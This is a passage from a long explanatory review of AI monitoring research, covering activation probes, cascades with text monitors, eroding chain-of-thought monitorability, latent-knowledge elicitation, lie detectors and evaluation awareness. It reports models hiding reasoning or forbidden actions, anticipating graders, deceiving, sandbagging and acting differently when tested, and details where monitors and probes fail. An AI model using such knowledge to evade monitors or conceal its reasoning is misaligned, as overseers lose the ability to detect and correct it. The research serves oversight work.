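|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of all tokens | −0.94 | −0.99 |
| Last token | Score of the final token only | −1 | −1 |
| Maximum | Highest single score | 5 | 5 |
| Moving average | Each step averages the new score with the previous result; the highest result counts | 5.0 | 2 |
| Rolling mean | Average of every run of ten tokens; the highest average counts | 5 | −0.4 |
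| Attention | Weighted average, with weights that the probe learns | 2.6 | −0.2 |

The mean and the last token miss the harmful request, while the maximum and the moving average wrongly flag the harmless one because of a single word. Only the rolling mean and attention classify both prompts correctly.

An attention probe learns two vectors. One, v, measures how strongly a token indicates harm. The other, q, measures how much that token should count:

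S = Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)(v·hⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

The table uses assumed values of q·hⱼ, 5 for the alarming tokens and 0 for the others. This gives each alarming token a weight of about 148 and each of the others a weight of 1, so the ten tokens of the harmful request account for 60 per cent of the total weight.

The example suits rules that look for a short burst of evidence. Averaging over the whole conversation works better when the evidence is spread across it. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention, the plain mean and an average weighted by the token scores themselves were best at recognising high-stakes conversations. Using the last token did consistently badly. Rules based on a maximum came close only on a dataset of doctor-patient conversations, perhaps because specific words mattered more there.

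### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful conversations and also flags more harmless ones, so the developer has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues make this decision explicit. They choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of the error rates on a validation set, a collection of examples that they keep apart from both the training and the test data:

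weighted error = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless prompts about cybersecurity, so cutting false alarms on ordinary prompts by 0.1 percentage points makes up for missing one more attack in every hundred. The reasoning is that attacks are very rare, so a monitor that often stopped ordinary users would do more damage than it prevented. A developer worried about catastrophic misuse might reasonably choose other weights, which could change the ranking of the monitors.

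McKenzie and colleagues instead report the share of high-stakes cases that a monitor catches when its threshold flags 1 per cent of low-stakes ones. Even 1 per cent can mean far too many false alarms when the monitor checks millions of conversations and almost all are harmless.

### Why the extra cost is small

A text monitor has to process the whole conversation with a second language model. If that model is as capable as the first, monitoring can double the cost of running the system. A probe uses activations that the first model has already computed. In a large model an activation might hold 8,000 numbers, so a linear probe does about 8,000 multiplications per token, whereas a text monitor with 8 billion weights does about 8 billion, a million times as many. McKenzie and colleagues also report a millionfold saving over text monitors of similar accuracy. Kramár and colleagues report a saving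 of more than 10,000-fold.

The software can update an attention probe's output after each new token without starting again, because it can keep the two sums in the formula and add one term to each. This works even though each new token changes the weights of all earlier tokens relative to the total.

Running a probe requires access to the model's activations. A company that rents a model through an interface receives only text, so the provider would have to run the probe for it. A probe also fits one particular model, so the developer generally has to train a new probe when the model's weights change. This takes little work once the labelled examples exist.

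### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether a probe trained entirely on artificial conversations would work on more realistic ones. They defined a high-stakes interaction as one in which the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, such as a request for medical or investment advice. To create the training examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o first invented situations and then wrote messages that users might send in them, in varying tones, lengths and languages. The researchers removed examples in which a few words revealed whether the stakes were high.

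The test set had about 6,500 examples from six other sources, including medical notes, mental health conversations and records of models using software tools. The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 across these sources. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes example scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes performed about as well as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion weights, but larger text monitors did better.

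The results are weaker at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, where the best probe caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes cases and the best text monitor caught 55 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to be used alone where a false alarm would directly affect a user.

Probes improve a good deal when they are also trained on examples from the setting where they will be used. Adding just 32 such examples to the training set improved them, and adding more made them outperform the best text monitor. The comparison is uneven, because the text monitors didn't get the same extra training.

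The test probably makes all the monitors look better than they would in use, because the researchers discarded examples that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence, and balanced the set so that half the examples were high-stakes. GPT-4o labelled both the test and training data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's standard for high stakes, although people who checked a sample of the labels largely agreed with them.

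Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words or short phrases. In one message, the writer had collected a food delivery through the emergency exit and wondered whether this was wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but stopped doing so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". A phrase such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious situation.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

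Kramár and colleagues took on a harder task, detecting prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Such prompts closely resemble legitimate ones, such as a student's question about how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 or a programmer's request for a review of code that might contain security holes. The probe reads activations only on the user's input, not on the model's reply.

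The training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, but Gemini users can submit up to about a million tokens, for instance by pasting in an entire software project. The researchers therefore built long test prompts from public code, each containing either an ordinary coding request or a harmful one. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Existing probes missed most of these. A linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of long ones, and an attention probe missed 10 and 88 per cent. This may be because the other tokens in a long prompt outweigh the harmful ones. In the imaginary prompts above, if the ten harmful tokens sit among 900,000 others instead of 990, their share of the attention weight falls from 60 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent, and the combined score is almost the same as if they weren't there.

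Training on long prompts would fix this, and an attention probe trained that way did well. But the activations for so many tokens didn't fit in the chips' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues instead looked for combining rules that would carry over from short prompts to long ones.

Their first design, MultiMax, has several "heads", each with its own vector for measuring harm. Each head contributes the score of its highest-scoring token, and the probe adds these up:

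S = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

where yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small neural network has processed it. Harmless text can't dilute a maximum. It does, however, provide a million chances for some innocent token to score highly. One version of MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

The researchers selected a compromise between attention and the rolling mean for further work. It computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. This reduces the influence of a single odd token and prevents text elsewhere in the prompt from diluting the result.

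The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. Both designs they took from this search resembled MultiMax, and the better one matched the researchers' own probes.

The table gives error rates in per cent for three of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to act as a text monitor.

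| | Linear probe, mean | Attention probe | Rolling attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security prompts flagged | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
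| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Weighted error on all tests | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The new probe's error rate was half of Flash's on long attacks and on harmless questions about security, but twice Flash's on attacks that develop over several turns of conversation. The training set contained only 41 of these multi-turn attacks. In the overall results reported by Kramár and colleagues, Flash (2.04 per cent error) and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21) did better than all the new probes (2.50 at best), and only the smallest model, Flash Lite (3.71), did worse. This does not match their statement that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, though the uncertainty is wide enough that "comparable" fairly describes the new probes and the two larger models. Both probes and language models can also fail as monitors when someone deliberately tries to evade them.

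A probe's design affected its error much more than its random starting point did. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This typically reduced the weighted test error by 0.3 percentage points, whereas the gap between the best design and the averaging linear probe was nearly 4 points. On public datasets whose test examples resembled the training examples, however, an ordinary attention probe did as well as any of the new designs. The more elaborate designs help when conditions change between training and use, as they usually do in a product with many users.

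Google used these findings when it added probes that detect cyber misuse to the public versions of Gemini. This is good evidence that probes are practical at a very large scale. The published error rates come from test sets, some built from real traffic, and don't measure how many attackers the deployed system has stopped. The study also doesn't cover monitoring the model's own output or stopping a reply partway through.

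### Cascades

Since a probe takes almost no compute and a text monitor is usually more accurate, developers can run the probe on everything and the text monitor only where it is likely to help. This arrangement is called a *cascade*. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and passes the rest to the text monitor for a decision.

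The cost per prompt is

cost = probe cost + share passed on × text monitor cost

If the probe uses a ten-thousandth as much compute per prompt as the text monitor and passes 5 per cent of prompts on to it, the cascade uses 5.01 per cent as much compute as running the text monitor on every prompt.

A developer can choose the thresholds by starting with a system that sends every prompt to the text monitor, then having the probe classify the prompts with the most extreme scores instead. At each step, the developer moves whichever threshold adds the least error per call saved to the text monitor. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe correctly classifies some prompts that the text monitor gets wrong. A cascade with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. Most of the differences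 are within the margin of error.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the text monitor the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median, and averaged the two monitors' scores for those cases. With a fine-tuned text monitor of 8 billion weights, sending 40 per cent of cases gave the same accuracy as sending all of them. Adding the probe improved even text monitors that were worse than the probe. With the strongest text monitor, it reduced the computation needed but didn't raise the best accuracy.

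Google DeepMind's interpretability team would like the same arrangement for misbehaviour by the model itself, with probes as a first layer against scheming, deception and sabotage. More resource-intensive investigations of flagged cases could then filter out the false alarms. The evidence from cyber misuse only partly applies, because labelled examples of scheming models are scarcer than those of harmful requests.

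### How much a second monitor adds

Cheapness is one reason to use a probe. The other is the chance of catching what a text monitor misses, which shrinks as their errors overlap. In practice the overlap is probably partial. Suppose that a text monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful cases and a probe misses 20 per cent, that both examine everything, and that either can raise the alarm. With miss rates a and b, and a correlation of ρ between the misses, the share that escapes both is

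P(both miss) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The first term is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The square root is √(0.09 × 0.16) = 0.12. If the errors are independent, ρ is zero and 2 per cent of harmful cases get past both monitors. If the correlation is 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.06 = 8 per cent. The joint miss rate is highest, at 10 per cent, when the correlation is two thirds and the probe misses everything that the text monitor misses.

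The probe catches eight of every ten harmful cases that the text monitor misses if the two monitors' errors are independent, but only two if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. A correlation of this size would not be surprising, because unusual or ambiguous cases are difficult for any monitor.

A cascade works differently, because the text monitor never examines a case that the probe has cleared. If the probe screens everything and the text monitor has to confirm each alarm, a harmful case escapes when either of them misses it. The total is

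P(either misses) = a + b − P(both miss)

which is 28 per cent with independent errors and 22 per cent with a correlation of 0.5. Independent errors make this arrangement worse. The remedy is to set the probe's threshold low, so that it clears only what is almost certainly harmless. McKenzie and colleagues note that their probes catch substantially more cases at false-positive rates of 20 to 40 per cent, which would be intolerable for users but acceptable for a first filter. A developer with a tight budget might choose such a cascade, while one who cares most about rare catastrophic cases would do better to run both monitors on everything and let either raise the alarm.

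Evidence on how much the errors of probes and text monitors overlap is indirect. A probe improved text monitors weaker than itself, which suggests that their errors differ, as do the contrasting results for Flash and the rolling attention probe. But averaging two noisy scores can help even when the errors overlap considerably. A developer needs to know what share of the text monitor's misses the probe catches on the kind of case that matters.

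### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

The text monitors in these experiments read conversations with users. To catch misbehaviour by the model itself, developers rely heavily on its written reasoning, or chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But the reasoning can omit what influenced an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on questions with misleading hints. In 11.8 per cent of cases where a hint influenced the answer, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it.

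The gaps have since widened in some of the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, a model performs a task and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a programming exercise. The score combines the share of cases with the behavior that the monitor catches and the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. OpenAI gave the monitor the model's reasoning alone, its actions and outputs alone, or everything.

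Monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, whether they saw only the reasoning or everything. The main cause was that Astra wrote less, sometimes nothing, and left out the evidence that a monitor needs. Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote more, but in a few tests it remained. On some health questions, for example, a change the testers made to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale.

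Monitors that saw only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of this was a real improvement, since Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them, but it was also because Astra was worse at hiding forbidden actions.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. The test pairs an ordinary question with an instruction about the form of the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then answered correctly. A model that can control its reasoning in this way could also leave a plan out of it, although following such an instruction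 is not itself deception.

Astra can also do more without written reasoning. Evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, which suggests that it still writes some readable reasoning on the hardest tasks.

Anthropic's findings are similar but less detailed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, warned that the chain of thought alone may no longer be enough to monitor the most capable models reliably. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026), published in September, reported that the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling its own reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this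 "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor".

*Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, a blog post by akulakov, describes an earlier case that bears more directly on activations. Anthropic examined a model from April 2026 with a tool that puts activations into words. The tool's output described the model working out what an automatic grader would check, but none of this appeared in the model's written reasoning. Such descriptions can be wrong, so this one is only a lead to follow up.

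The cause of the decline is uncertain. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several proposed explanations, including training that penalises models for what a monitor sees, and reasoning that accidentally leaks into what the graders score. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure of this sort acted on Astra's reasoning. It found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning (training by reward), as did its ability to work without writing anything down.

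### What the decline means for probes

A good probe becomes more useful when a model's written reasoning becomes less informative. Suppose a text monitor's miss rate rises from 10 to 30 per cent while the probe's stays at 20. If their errors are independent, the share of harmful cases that both miss rises from 2 to 6 per cent. Of every 100 harmful cases, the probe catches 24 that the text monitor misses, up from 8. OpenAI says that activation monitoring is one of the alternatives it is investigating, and that it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned.

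But none of OpenAI's measurements of Astra tests a probe, so the decline is not evidence that probes work. Astra's control over its written reasoning also doesn't show whether it can control its activations. For now, the obvious substitute for reading a model's reasoning is watching its actions. OpenAI's tests indicate that highly destructive actions are usually enough by themselves to reveal misbehavior. Actions are much less informative about subtler faults, such as deliberately poor work on safety research, which looks like an honest failure.

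Reading activations could add most in detecting these subtler faults, but they are also the faults for which monitoring in use has produced the least evidence. The Gemini probes and those of McKenzie and colleagues look for properties of a conversation that a person could find by reading it. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether there are dangerous states that only activations reveal. To train a probe for unwritten plans, researchers would need examples of a model that has such a plan and doesn't mention it, and they would have to identify those examples without relying on the text.

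## Finding out what a model knows when people cannot check its answers

People have to label the examples used to train a monitor, and they often judge the answers used to train a model. Both jobs get harder as models do work that their supervisors can't evaluate. A reviewer may be unable to tell whether a long program contains a security hole, or whether a summary of 500 papers leaves out the ones that disagree. If reviewers reward answers that look right, training favours those answers even when they are false. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising work that people cannot judge unaided.

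The main proposals rely on people judging text that models write. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. Each model has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's argument, so the person can check that step without solving the whole problem. In AI-assisted review, a second model lists possible errors in the first model's work and a person checks the list. Both methods fail when the decisive fact is missing from the text or the person can't verify it. If the model's activations represent that fact, reading them might help.

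### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes camera images and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The AI searches through many sequences for one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

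To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some form have worked out what would happen to the camera. This is *latent knowledge*, information that a model uses but doesn't report. The natural way to extract it is to train a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the answers in simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

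At least two different reporters would fit those answers perfectly. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's conclusions into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. The two agree whenever the person is right, which includes every correctly labelled training example. When the camera shows a fake diamond, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. If people mislabel some training examples, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces their mistakes.

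Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible counterexample. They don't claim that training would produce the simulator. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for solutions. One idea in its *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a convincing fake. But a reporter could earn that reward by adding randomness to its answers. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, the center later turned to looking for cases where the predictor's forecast of a visible diamond has an unusual internal cause.

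### Searching for truth without labels

Since the trouble comes from human labels, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". It records the activations on each and subtracts the average for all texts with the same answer, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average, over all questions, of

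loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes a probe that achieves this by outputting 0.5 every time. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.1, the loss is 0.01. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Swapping the first pair to 0.1 and 0.9 also gives 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate.

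"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had already been trained on most of the data, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. The paper also tested whether starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions would mislead the models. This had little effect on most of them, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of CCS applied to UnifiedQA's activations rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

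Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss without any information about the answers. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they contain the word "banana". Suppose the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the word is there, and the reverse when it isn't. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, its minimum.

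The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test this, the researchers gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. From many of the 50 random starting points, CCS learned to distinguish the two words perfectly but classified the reviews no better than chance. Two standard methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data also picked up the added words. In a more realistic version, each prompt contained a randomly assigned opinion from a character called Alice, and the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's. However, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and in a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when her opinions were even more emphatic.

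The activations still contained the information about the reviews, but less prominently. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most obvious difference between the paired texts and then finds the next most obvious one, which may not be knowledge. A probe that reports Alice's opinion resembles the human simulator in the vault example. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates would believe.

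### Probes trained on lies

Much later work uses labels again. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained one of the best-known deception probes on true scientific statements, each presented once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. Since the statement is the same both times, any difference in its activations comes from the instruction. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. They trained another version on short role-plays in which a character has an incentive either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. In one of their tests, a simulated trading bot can trade on an inside tip and then lie to its boss about it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls the work "a nice proof of concept".

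*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that these probes and six others did less well on role-play. The researchers had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and asked about 100 questions on which each character would be wrong. In the first test, the false answers followed the character's prompt and the true ones followed an ordinary prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, both answers followed the character's prompt. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and a lower figure means the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

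| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-plays with an incentive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

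The last column suggests what went wrong. One of its questions asks for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", has the wrong brackets, while the incorrect "[11]" follows the instruction. Nearly every earlier probe rated the incorrect reply higher. Developers train models to be honest, so a dishonest answer usually breaks a rule as well, and a probe may learn to detect rule-breaking instead of dishonesty. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. This makes the new probe's perfect score in the last column unsurprising. Its results on role-play are better evidence, because its training data included no such characters.

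The test counts a falsehood spoken in character as a lie. A probe for intent to deceive might reasonably not flag a model that is openly playing a flat-earther, but its score should then be near 0.5, not 0.33.

Probes also fail when the material changes in other ways. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple affirmative statements were almost perfect on them from the fourth layer onwards, but got nearly all negated versions wrong up to the tenth layer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that truth probes carry over between most subjects but fail on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. This is a problem for oversight, which needs to detect this kind of lie.

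### Why good labels are hard to get

A lie detector's AUROC means little if the test labels are wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as *strategic deception*, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and an opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs in order to change what the opponent believes. The AI systems that most worry safety researchers would resemble the poker player, but a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be more like the opossum.

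Role-play makes the labels still more doubtful. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether they are safe after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were. MASK would label the reply dishonest, but it also described the agent's "ramrod straight" posture, so the model may have been writing fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

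A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. They think Gemini had come to believe this, in which case its answer was false but not a lie.

They consider several ways around the problem and find each useful but incomplete. Labels taken from the chain of thought cover only the deception that a model writes down. Researchers can train a model to hold a particular belief and lie about it, but then they must show that it really holds the belief. Labelling known falsehoods instead of deception makes examples easier to produce, but does not settle the questions about role-play and belief.

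Researchers have nevertheless made progress by trying to detect falsehoods rather than deliberate lies. Von Klinski and colleagues asked the ordinary assistant each question five times, kept only questions that it answered correctly, and counted any contradiction of those answers as a lie. This ignores intent, but that is often acceptable for oversight, because someone who relies on an answer needs to know if it is false, whatever the cause.

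A post on Anthropic's alignment blog offers another explanation for the detectors' failures. The detectors may have learned the wrong features because developers trained them on lies written by people or other models. The post therefore uses lies that open-weight models produced themselves, in 12 settings. Smith and colleagues are also hopeful about agents, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that every test passed, the deletion is evidence of what it knew.

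### Lie detectors on larger models

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models ranging from 2 billion to a trillion weights. One was a language model that read the chain of thought. Another asked 50 unrelated yes-no questions after the suspicious answer and looked for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The other two were a probe of Goldowsky-Dill's kind and a new probe that reads the model's activations as it answers whether it lied in its last message. When the models were prompted to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable ones.

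Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, and checked that the beliefs had taken hold by examining the models' chains of thought and testing the models on new tasks. Every detector except the one that read the chain of thought did much worse on these models. That detector had a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared), partly because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible in the chain of thought. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

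More varied training data may help. The new probe's training questions were all about which country a famous city is in. *Telling FIBS* (2026) instead used 163,016 transcripts of 28 broad types. On seven of the hidden-belief models, its probe had a median AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the probe based on a question about lying. Most of the transcripts did not come from the model under test, so the variety of the lies may matter more than who wrote them. But the comparison used lies that a monitor had already flagged in the chain of thought, so it doesn't measure what the probe adds to reading the text. The paper also reports catching deception that models did not put into words.

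A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its threshold is set to allow few false positives. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results in the work of Gemini agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of the falsified runs at a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent at one that flagged 1 per cent. These false-positive rates are per turn, so if the errors were independent, a 2 per cent rate would produce at least one false alarm in about a third of honest 20-turn runs. The activations also came from running Gemini's transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so the probe was in effect a text monitor and could not detect anything that Gemini had left out of the transcript.

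Ordinary text monitors also did better than expected in a lie-detection competition described by EleutherAI, a research group. A small model that read the conversation detected most forms of deception by much larger models. One of its strengths was that it could use its own knowledge as a stand-in for the larger model's. This approach fails when the monitor lacks the relevant knowledge, which is when scalable oversight is most needed.

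### Secrets that models were trained to keep

Secret-keeping models allow a more direct comparison of white-box and black-box methods, because the researchers know what there is to find. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another follows encoded instructions but won't reveal them. The third answers as though it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it. A smaller model acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret.

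The black-box methods used only text. In a *prefill attack*, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. They also had the model write the user's next message, in case it had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. The white-box methods included the *logit lens*, which multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix to show which words it would make most likely. Another white-box method gave the auditor the most active sparse autoencoder features.

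On ordinary questions, the auditor generally did better with the white-box methods than with the transcript alone. These methods gave almost no benefit on the original models, so the information came from the secret-keeping training. When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the two text methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. The white-box methods helped less, because a model can refuse to answer without representing the secret at that moment. Almost nothing worked on the secret word at first, though prefill attacks worked better when used to ask for it in another language.

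In an earlier draft, the white-box methods looked far better at finding the secret word. The researchers had trained that model only on material related to the secret, which biased its activations towards the word even in unrelated conversations. When they added ordinary chat to the training data, most of the advantage disappeared. Results on deliberately faulty models can therefore depend heavily on how researchers introduced the fault.

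*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. It used 90 questions that the models often answered falsely but sometimes correctly, which shows that the models have the information. Text methods again did well. Showing a model 16 honest answers to unrelated questions, or having it continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" speaks, drew out many more facts. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. Training on general examples of honesty was the most effective method for one smaller model, raising the share of known facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26 to 73 per cent.

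To detect false answers, the researchers showed the censored model its own reply as if another model had written it, and asked whether the reply was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. A linear probe did worse than the model's own judgments on the larger of the two models tested and about as well on the smaller one, but needed less computation. Asking a model to judge its own answers may work less well if the model is actively trying to hide something. The models tested had learned to avoid certain topics, and a few unrelated examples were often enough to get them to discuss those topics.

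### Using a lie detector in oversight

Lie detectors are already accurate enough to help decide which answers people should check. In Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues' *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a lie detector flags suspicious responses for closer review while a developer labels training data. A false alarm here only takes some of a reviewer's time. Smith and colleagues mention a similar use in debate, where each side could have a tool to detect the other's deception.

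A lie detector can only score what a model asserts, as the post on Anthropic's blog points out, and a model can hide a great deal without saying anything false. The vault's predictor, for example, makes no false statement when it predicts a video of a fake diamond, so a lie detector has nothing to catch until someone asks whether the diamond is there. AISI's *Interpretability* agenda therefore proposes asking the model about specific claims and reading its activations as it answers. It also asks whether existing probes find what a model believes, which would make them direct translators, or what it thinks the user believes, which would make them human simulators.

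The published tests can't yet settle this for questions people can't answer, because researchers need the right answers to measure a probe's accuracy. Until they find another way to validate probes, a high probe score is a good reason to investigate an answer, but a low score is not a good reason to trust it.

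## Testing models that recognise a test

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how it will behave. Developers usually test this by putting the model in invented situations and counting how often it behaves badly. This count predicts behaviour in real use only if the model acts the same way in both settings. A model may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*.

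### What a clean score is worth

Suppose a model recognises a share q of its tests. It misbehaves at rate r₁ in those and at rate r₀ in the others. The tests will then show

measured rate = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀

If a model recognises 80 per cent of the tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 5 per cent of the rest, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 1 per cent. In ordinary use, where few situations look like tests, the rate would be closer to 5 per cent.

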